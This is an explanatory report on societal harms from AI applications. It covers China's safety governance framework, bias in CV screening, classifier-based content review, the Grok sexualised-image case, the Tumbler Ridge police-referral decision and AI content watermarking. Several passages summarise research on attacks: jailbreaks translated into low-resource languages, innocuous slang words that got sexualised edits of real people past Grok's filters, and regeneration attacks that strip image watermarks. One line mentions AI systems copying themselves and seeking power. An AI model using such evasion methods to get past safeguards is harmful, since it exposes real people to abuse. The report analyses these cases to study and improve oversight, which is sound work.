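# Reducing the societal harms of AI applications: content review, accountability and human oversight in deployment

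## What derived societal risks are, and who could prevent them

Derived societal risks of artificial intelligence are harms to society that arise from the widespread use of AI applications. They can occur even when the systems involved work as their makers intended. Examples include the loss of entry-level jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots, large amounts of synthetic content that make news harder to trust, and hiring tools that repeat the same small bias across thousands of decisions.

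AI can harm society even when there is no technical fault or culprit, as may happen when firms stop hiring school-leavers because software now does the work. Anyone who wants to limit this kind of damage has to start from how many organisations use AI, what they use it for, and who supervises it. Other harms can be traced more directly, since an engineer can look for the fault when a chatbot invents a court ruling, and the police can look for a fraudster who clones a voice.

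The term "derived societal risks" comes from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures published in September 2025. One of its three classes of risk covers "derivative" risks from AI applications. The publisher was the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes technical standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as the joint work of government-linked technical bodies, research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

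### The three classes in China's framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by their source. Inherent risks are technical weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people misuse or abuse AI. Derivative risks are AI's effects on social structure, the natural environment, culture and ethical norms, and the possibility that AI escapes human control. Version 3.0 is the current version. It keeps the three classes and adds much more on AI agents (systems that carry out a task through a series of actions). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) dates its release to 14 September 2026.

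The third class was added in 2025. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) had only the first two, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Version 1.0 contained a vague sentence about AI unsettling traditional views of employment, fertility and education. Version 2.0 gave these concerns their own heading and stated them far more bluntly.

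Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes much of the new material. TC260 argues that as capital, technology and data become more important to the economy, labour loses value and demand for traditional labour falls markedly. It also says that disorderly construction of computing centres is speeding up consumption of electricity, land and water. It warns that products that interact in human-like ways can make users emotionally dependent and so shape their behaviour, and that changing attitudes to work, childbirth and education could disturb the social order. Sheehan and Singer add the fear that reliance on AI tools could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity".

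The same class includes loss of control, in which future systems acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humanity for power. That danger would come from the systems' own behaviour, however many people use them. It calls for different controls, so the following sections do not cover it.

Discrimination is harder to classify. In version 3.0, TC260 treats algorithmic bias as an inherent risk, arising from flaws in design or training data, whereas SESEC lists the amplification of bias among the derivative risks of version 2.0. Both classifications make sense, because skewed training data is a technical defect that becomes a social pattern when a thousand employers use systems with the same skew. If derived societal risks are those whose harm grows out of widespread use, they include repeated discrimination, whatever its technical origin, and a polluted information supply.

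Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on the setting in which people use the application, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Scale matters most here because a CV-screening tool poses different problems in one shop than in half the shops of a country. But TC260's planned grading standard covers AI *applications*, and if graders assess them one at a time, ten competing tools could each receive a moderate grade while together shutting newcomers out of a whole occupation.

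TC260's proposals for dealing with these harms are less developed than its description of them. The framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures, and the most concrete pairings that Sheehan and Singer report address catastrophic risks, by keeping weapons knowledge out of training data and fitting circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 further measures across research, deployment, operation and use. One of them, advice to users against overuse, bears directly on dependence and learning. Others, such as keeping logs and watermarking output, help with the information supply and with tracing errors. It is hard to see what technical countermeasure could address falling demand for labour, and wages, taxes and training policy are outside a cybersecurity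 committee's reach.

None of this binds anyone directly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Framework 2.0 as voluntary guidance for policymakers and organisations. But the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed about version 3.0 for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called the framework a ruler against which regulators can measure companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such documents into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Their evidence is that standards for labelling AI-generated content followed the first version within about a year, and that TC260 began recruiting drafters for a grading standard ten days after the second.

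Emotional dependence has already moved from guidance into regulation in China. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) describes Chinese interim measures that require providers of human-like AI services to prevent "overdependence". Rules on jobs may take longer. Sheehan and Singer report that most of China's binding AI rules so far have been driven by control of politically sensitive content, with labour and discrimination as secondary concerns.

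Other writers classify these risks differently. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, distinguishes misuse, accidents and malfunctions, loss of control, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Tse separates two kinds of risk that TC260 puts in one class. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contrasts misuse, which often has direct targets, with "social cognition and structural risks", which accumulate through changing jobs, the use of AI in schools, recommendations, automated decisions and long-term dependence on tools. It treats damage to the public information environment as a further category. All three schemes separate slow, society-wide effects from crime and malfunction.

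### From the model developer to the applicant

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The company rents a language model from an AI laboratory and adds instructions, a scoring formula and an interface for recruiters. A supermarket chain buys the tool and sets the cut-off at 60. A recruiter phones the applicants above the cut-off, and those below it get a rejection email.

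Five parties take part in that email, and each has a different view of what is going on.

| Party | In the example | Can change | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI laboratory | Training data, the model's general behaviour, terms of use | Which employers screen with the model, and whom they reject |
| System developer | The software company | Instructions, scoring formula, tests before sale | How rejected applicants would have done in the job |
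| Deployer | The supermarket chain | Whether to use the tool, the cut-off, the time allowed for review | How the model arrives at a score, and results at other employers |
| User | The recruiter | Whether to follow a particular score | The pattern across all applicants |
| Affected person | The applicant | Little beyond the CV | The score, and often the fact that a tool produced it |

The word "developer" covers both the laboratory and the software company. In EU law, an organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name is called a "provider". Real cases often don't fit the table neatly. For example, a large bank might build its own screening system on a rented model, making it both system developer and deployer.

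TC260 wants separate safety duties for model developers, service providers and users. Experts quoted in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) say that no party can cope with AI risks alone, and the article describes companies carrying the main responsibility under government supervision. This division is sensible but incomplete, because a harm can build up along the chain without anyone neglecting an obvious duty. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI software to screen job applicants. The underlying model has learned a weak association between career breaks and poor performance from its training data. The software company's formula rewards continuous experience because customers asked for it. The supermarket chain sets a high cut-off because it has 300 applications for each post, and the recruiter never opens the rejected ones for the same reason. Parents returning to work then have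 almost no chance of an interview, even though the model developer, the software company, the supermarket chain and the recruiter could each defend their own decisions.

### Why these harms are hard to control

An invented example shows how a large harm can escape notice. Suppose 500 employers use the tool, and each receives applications from 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified. The tool passes 30 per cent of the men and 27 per cent of the women, so each employer sees, on average, three fewer women than men pass. Chance alone typically shifts that gap by about six people in either direction, so even a conscientious personnel manager would find nothing odd. Across all 500 employers, 1,500 fewer women than men pass, which is roughly ten times the typical effect of chance.

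In this example, the tool rejected 73 women at one employer. About 70 of them would have been rejected even if the tool had treated them as it treated the men, and the other three lost an interview because of the skew. Nobody can tell which three, so a rejected woman who suspects discrimination has a 4 per cent chance of being right about her own case. That is weak ground for a complaint, even though the discrimination is real. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that automated recruitment and credit approval have already led to discrimination in practice.

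In employment, too, each company's contribution to the harm is small, but here the AI system makes no error. Wang and Wu (2026), in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, point out that one company may have sound business reasons to employ fewer people, but if many companies do so, they can put pressure on the whole economy. Even without layoffs, a growing firm that recruits fewer beginners removes the posts in which young people would have gained experience.

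Figures from the Bank of Korea, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites, fit that description. Between June 2022 and June 2026 the number of employed Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries, which makes a general slump there a less likely explanation. It is still unclear how much of the fall is due to AI, because the number of young people may also have shrunk, and exposure measures what AI could do in an industry, which is not always what employers use it for. Even if AI caused most of the decline, nobody could identify from these figures any employer who did wrong or any young person who would otherwise have had a job.

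Companies have little reason to try to prevent this kind of harm on their own. An employer that keeps its trainees bears the whole cost but prevents only a small part of the damage. Voluntary agreements have so far focused on other risks. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a joint commitment at the White House that provides for internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards. Wang and Wu observe that it mainly covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and leaves out employment and the distribution of income.

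In the CV example, the software company is best placed to detect the overall effect, since scores from all 500 employers may pass through its servers. It could look for the gap of 1,500 if it knew the applicants' sex and had a reason to check, and law or contracts could provide both. Even then, it would have no data from rival tools and could not tell whether applicants rejected by one employer found work at another. Effects that cross borders are harder still to detect, which is one reason why *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* calls any single country's measures insufficient.

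Harms may also worsen one another. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores how disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power could interact and leave society worse off than either would alone. This is a theoretical possibility, not a measured effect. If Bales is right, an agency that monitors only the labour market and another that monitors only the media could both underestimate the harm.

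### Where a control can act

Controls can be applied before release, at each output, across all use, or after harm. Before the CV tool goes on sale, the software company can run several thousand test CVs through it and compare pass rates, and the supermarket chain can refuse to buy a tool without such a test. Each time the tool scores a CV, software can block or flag the score, and a recruiter can read the CV and overrule it. Across all use, someone can pool results from many employers and look for gaps that no single employer would notice. After harm, an applicant can complain, a regulator can demand the records, a court can award damages, and the developer can return to an earlier version.

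How much can be done at each of these points depends on the harm. A test before release could find the three-point gap between men and women, which a recruiter reading one CV at a time almost certainly could not detect. Emotional dependence grows over months of conversation in which each message may look harmless, so checking individual outputs will miss much of it. When entry-level jobs are lost, there is no faulty output to correct and usually no identifiable claimant to compensate. That leaves mainly measures that apply across all use, most of which governments would have to take.

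## How requests and outputs are screened, and when people review them

Content review means checking what users ask of an AI system and what it produces. It suits harms that are visible in a single message or picture, such as a threat or a fake nude. At the large AI companies, software does nearly all of this checking, and people read only the small share of conversations the software flags.

### From the usage policy to the appeal

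Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photo to a chatbot and asks it to remove the colleague's clothes. The company's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product, forbids this. Every later step of screening and review applies that policy, so vague wording will lead to inconsistent decisions, however good the software is.

The request goes first to a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories and is usually much smaller than the chatbot. It returns a score, say 0.93 out of 1 for "sexual image of a real person", and the software blocks the request if the score is above a threshold the company has chosen. Otherwise, the request reaches the main model, which its developer has trained to refuse some requests. If the model complies, a second classifier examines the picture before the user sees it, because a request can look harmless but produce a harmful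 picture, for example if the man uses slang or spreads the request over several messages.

Most cases end there, within seconds and without human involvement. Others go into a queue, where a reviewer reads the conversation around the flagged message. The reviewer may do nothing, warn the user, ban the account or, rarely, report the user to the authorities. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI uses software to scan content in real time and send high-risk cases to people, and it may share account data with the police if there is a credible threat.

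A user who disagrees with a block or a ban can appeal, ideally to someone other than the first reviewer. But people can only appeal decisions they know about, and a user reported to the police may never find out.

### Why most flags are wrong

A lower screening threshold catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate questions from people such as novelists and nurses. The severity of this tradeoff depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

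Suppose a service has 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier performs very well, flagging 95 per cent of the dangerous conversations and only 0.1 per cent of the rest. It then flags 950 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of flags are false alarms. At three minutes per flag, reviewers need about 5,000 hours. If this is one day's traffic, the company needs around 720 people working seven-hour shifts every day for a single category of harm.

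The next table adds a lower and a higher threshold for the same imaginary service.

| Threshold | Dangerous found | Dangerous missed | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (finds 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 990 | 10 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 hours |
| Middle (finds 95%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 950 | 50 | about 100,000 | 0.9% | 5,000 hours |
| High (finds 80%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 800 | 200 | about 10,000 | 7% | 540 hours |

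The best row depends on what happens after a flag. A million mistaken flags may be tolerable if each one only adds a helpline number to the chatbot's answer, but they would do serious harm if each one closed an account. So it makes sense for a company to set a separate threshold for each action.

It can also have a second, slower model re-read the flags before people do. If that model keeps 95 per cent of the true flags from the middle row and discards 95 per cent of the false ones, about 5,900 flags remain, of which 15 per cent are correct. Reviewing them takes about 300 hours. The real gain is probably smaller, because the two models are likely to make mistakes on the same material, such as crime fiction.

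### Measured accuracy, and who bears the errors

The classifier in the example performs close to what developers have measured under favourable conditions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that Anthropic had built to block requests for help with weapons such as chemical and biological agents. The test used thousands of synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The model alone blocked 14 per cent of them, and adding classifiers on both requests and outputs raised this to more than 95 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 380,000 extra refusals in 100 million conversations. Weapons are also comparatively easy to screen for, since a recipe for nerve gas looks much the same whoever asks for it. Violent stories are harder, because whether one is a fantasy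 or a plan depends on the person writing it.

Average figures can hide large differences between languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried several of these languages got a usable answer from GPT-4 to 79 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, and developers have worked on the problem. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its new moderation classifier beat the previous one in 98 per cent of the 40 languages tested. But improving on a weak starting point doesn't mean that speakers of Khmer get the same protection as speakers of English.

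Error rates also differ between groups who share a language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. This was partly because the people who labelled the training data had often misread dialect as abuse, and the classifiers learned to repeat their mistakes. When the researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, they marked fewer such tweets as offensive. The study predates today's language models, so its figures are weak evidence about current products, but the same mechanism applies wherever a classifier learns from human labels. A company that publishes only one overall error rate will not reveal such differences between groups.

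### China's numerical standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. It lists 31 types of risk. Eight fall under the heading "socialist core values", which covers subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest concern commercial violations, individual rights such as privacy and reputation, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

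A provider has to prepare word lists and banks of test questions, then draw samples from the question banks and check the model's answers.

| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Updated at least | Test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | Weekly | No pass mark of its own |
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | Monthly | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software; at least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
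| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | 300 checked by people; at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | 300 checked by people; at most 5% refused |

The test in the last row is unusual and useful because it penalises excessive caution. Without it, a provider could get an excellent safety score by having its model refuse almost everything. Its questions have to cover subjects that a cautious company might prefer its model to avoid, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health.

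The standard also requires providers to reject any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". Once the service is running, they must screen what users type and announce in advance that they will suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. They must also have monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, and a complaints channel with time limits.

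The pass marks are less strict than they look. A model can fail one test question in ten and still pass. The 90 per cent requirement is in the main text, but the 95 and 5 per cent limits on refusals are in an appendix of reference methods. With samples of 300, a model that wrongly refuses 7 per cent of acceptable questions would still pass by chance about one time in ten. The tests also do not measure how much harm gets through in real use, where users keep inventing new wordings. The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so fast.

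A more basic objection is that a keyword list can block criticism of the government as effectively as it blocks child abuse material. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each of the eight "core values" risks but only 100 for each kind of discrimination. When a lawful opinion is on the list, more accurate screening censors it more thoroughly.

### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok's screening failed on a huge scale around New Year 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot, and his social network X has built it into its service. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses, explains how the failure happened.

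People could use Grok through a chatbot inside X, through a standalone app and website, or by addressing the @Grok account in a public thread, where its answers were public by default. The @Grok account began making images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including ones other people had posted. Users soon found that innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss" could get sexualised pictures of real people past the safeguards. xAI says it began investigating on 28 December, the same day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged roughly 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

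The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41 per cent of the posts it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation, estimated about three million sexualised images of men, women and children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in eleven days and scaled up the result. Its best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is therefore based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could move it by a fifth in either direction, though even the lowest plausible figure is appalling. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, presents 23,000 as a minimum and calls all of the images child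 sexual abuse material, but the estimate supports neither claim.

xAI blamed "adversarial users" who deliberately evaded its safeguards. That explains why checks on the request failed. It doesn't explain why so many finished pictures got through, since a classifier that examines the picture has no need to understand the slang. Human review could not have made up the difference. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Three people who spend three minutes on each picture can check 420 in a seven-hour day, and at the CCDH's estimated rate of 190 a minute, Grok made that many sexualised images in a little over two minutes.

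Controls had an effect once the companies tightened them. The Canadian commissioner reports that AI Forensics, a European research organisation, analysed more than 20,000 Grok images from the week around New Year and found people in minimal attire in over half of them. By 13 and 14 January the share was close to 10 per cent. X restricted the feature on 14 January, although some of the decline may reflect fading interest or earlier changes. Engadget noted that the standalone app reportedly still undressed people in images, so users blocked on X could use the app instead. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

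Regulators first had to decide who was responsible. X and xAI told the Canadian privacy commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it commercially. In June, he found that they had broken the law by processing people's images without valid consent. The companies had since added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that these worked, so the case remained unresolved. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, the commissioner cannot fine xAI or order it to suspend the tool, and would have to go to court.

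A Dutch court reached the same conclusion about responsibility and had stronger powers. It ordered Grok to stop making nude images without the subject's consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images*. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* reports that the judges noticed a contradiction in xAI's argument that generating child abuse material had become impossible and that nobody could guarantee this technically.

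The British case has moved slowly. The communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Three weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, it concluded that xAI itself fell outside its jurisdiction, which left the standalone Grok app out of the case. In February it announced an audit in which its researchers would test Grok from their own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October and had been narrowed to illegal content. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports that the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

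The EU's case could matter most for prevention, because it concerns what X did before launch. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform and submitted the report that EU law requires before such a change (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published by then assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had still not decided the case in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Ireland's data protection authority is running a separate inquiry, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*.

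### Removal within 48 hours

When screening fails and a picture is already online, the remaining option is to remove it. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI forgeries. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure, so that duty began only in May 2026, after the first wave of Grok images.

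The person in the picture, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that the person did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can take action against platforms that do not comply.

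For victims, this is a great improvement on appealing to a help desk. But the duty to remove a picture starts only when someone finds it and complains, and at the CCDH's estimated rate, Grok would have made almost 550,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours allowed for removing the first. The search for identical copies may miss altered ones. The law's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or explicit sexual conduct, which excludes many of the pictures Grok produced of people in underwear or bikinis. X's figures for Canada suggest that a system based on complaints can reach few of these images. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, and xAI had no reliable way to count such images in the standalone app.

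Free-expression groups object that the law encourages platforms to delete too much. Platforms risk a penalty for keeping an unlawful picture but face no liability for removing a lawful one in good faith, and the person who posted the removed picture has no statutory right to contest the decision. Someone could use a false request to suppress an embarrassing news photograph. Two days is also a short time to work out whether a stranger consented. A right to contest removals afterwards would reduce the danger to lawful pictures without making victims wait. Canada's proposed law would likewise require social media services to make such images, including deepfakes, inaccessible, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*.

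### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

Reporting a user affects a person, not just a piece of content, and reviewers often have to decide on thin evidence. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

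OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who assessed whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the case warranted a referral to law enforcement. They concluded that the user had broken the policy but found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referral at the time. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed.

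The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter* summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the user had described several scenarios involving gun violence, and that some staff saw in them an intention to commit real violence and urged senior managers to alert the police. So the classifier worked and the case reached people who took it seriously, but the rule for referral kept it from the police.

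Under that rule, a reviewer who read "imminent" strictly in June could have correctly found no imminent threat and still missed a future killer, because the attack came about eight months after the ban. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not reporting the account.

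The main argument for reporting sooner is that a banned user can open another account, as happened here, and the company may no longer see what that person is planning. Police can visit, speak to the family and check for weapons, which a reviewer cannot do. Therapists have faced a similar choice. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that they must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. But unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, a reviewer may have only a few pages of text from a stranger.

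Much of the resistance to police referrals arises because dangerous conversations are so rare that even a low error rate produces many false reports. Suppose reviewers check the roughly 101,000 flags in the earlier example, recognise 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly refer only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The police would receive 855 justified reports and about 1,000 about people who planned nothing. Some of those people will be writing thrillers, and others will be ill or in despair, and a visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous for them. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the wider concern as protecting privacy against surveillance by both companies and governments. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, including some it might have steered towards help. A referral system built for Canada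 would also be frightening in a country where the police arrest dissidents.

These objections are strong against automatic reporting and a low threshold, but much weaker against referring a case that trained reviewers have read in full and several consider a real threat, which seems to describe this one. A sensible system would first use intermediate steps, such as a helpline message or an assessment by a specialist in violent behaviour, and refer to the police only the cases that remain worrying. OpenAI says it now uses mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases.

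Canadian law gives companies little guidance. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls it uncertain whether OpenAI had any legal duty to report. Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require companies to disclose their criteria and procedures for notifying the police, and chatbot services to have emergency measures for crises. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

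Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge how good its old threshold was, because that would require knowing how many other accounts it banned for violent content without telling the police, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. One attacker among thousands of such users would make the reviewers' caution look very different than one among twenty. Even the record of this case remains closed. When announcing a lawsuit against OpenAI, British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

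## Marking AI-generated content so that its origin can be checked

Provenance marking leaves content available but attaches information showing that AI made or altered it, so a viewer, newsroom or platform can check where it came from. A mark doesn't show whether the content is true, since an AI-generated picture can illustrate a fact accurately and a genuine photograph can have a false caption.

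### Labels, metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear without any tool, such as "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture. It is easy to add and to understand, but anyone can crop it out or paste it onto a real photograph.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, such as the date and the camera model. Because anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata, many companies now sign it cryptographically under a standard called C2PA, named after the industry group that maintains it. The image generator computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the picture changes. It then writes a note containing the hash and a statement that AI made the picture, and signs the note with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture but leaves the note in place, the hash will no longer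 match, but if they delete the note, there is no signature or hash left to check.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. An image generator can shift the colours of many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a detector built for that pattern can find it. The pattern often survives a screenshot, which metadata never does. Zhao and colleagues showed in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024) that an attacker can still destroy the pattern by adding noise to the picture and having another AI model redraw it.

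Each kind of mark fails in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the EU's code of practice calls for both signed metadata and a watermark because no single technique is good enough.

### One picture from generation to display

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of smoke pouring from the hospital in a real town. The generator puts a label in the corner, signs the metadata and embeds a watermark. The person crops the picture and sends it to a friend, who posts a screenshot on a social network.

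| Step | Visible label | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | In the corner | Attached and valid | In the pixels |
| Cropping | Cut off | Signed again if the editing software supports C2PA; otherwise missing or invalid | Usually survives |
| Screenshot | Gone | Lost, because a screenshot is a new file | Usually survives |
| Upload | Gone | Gone | Usually survives compression |
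| Display | Returns only if the platform adds one | Gone | Helps only if the platform can read it |

When the picture reaches the public, only the watermark is left, and the social network may not have the right detector.

Marks can fail even when nobody edits the file. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, from a standards body for the news industry, describes how this happened in March 2026. Google and OpenAI recorded that a picture was made by AI inside a C2PA note, while Meta recorded it in an ordinary metadata field. Instagram apparently read the ordinary field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version of C2PA. A picture from Meta's generator could therefore be labelled on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, even with its mark intact.

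IPTC analysed an audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. LinkedIn labelled everything made with Google's and OpenAI's tools but nothing made with Meta's. Reading one more metadata field would have closed most of that gap.

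The results were still better than in October 2025, when Indicator published 516 AI posts on the same platforms and found labels on 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Both audits probably overstate how often platforms label deceptive content, since someone who wants to deceive can post a screenshot instead.

AI Forensics instead examined search results. On TikTok, about half of the posts with AI imagery had a label. On Instagram, three of 13 did (23 per cent), but that sample is too small to support any conclusion about the platform. This method also depends on researchers recognising AI images by eye, so the count may miss the most convincing fakes.

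### The test for watermarked text

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, since people copy text without its file. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a method that Adobe's *The AI Watermark Paradox* describes as one of the foundational approaches. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely.

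A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. The test compares that count with chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens, γ (gamma) is the share expected to be green by chance, and g is the number of green tokens. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the count varies by chance.

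An unmarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the surplus of 30 gives a z of about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. This is strong evidence, but a university that tested a million essays written by people could still expect a dozen or so false alarms.

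Length matters because the score grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If a text has the same 65 per cent share of green tokens but only 50 tokens in total, z falls to about 2.1, a score that roughly one unmarked text in 60 would reach by chance. At this share, a text needs 178 tokens to reach z = 4. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the EU code set a similar threshold for very short texts, at 200 tokens or about 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that.

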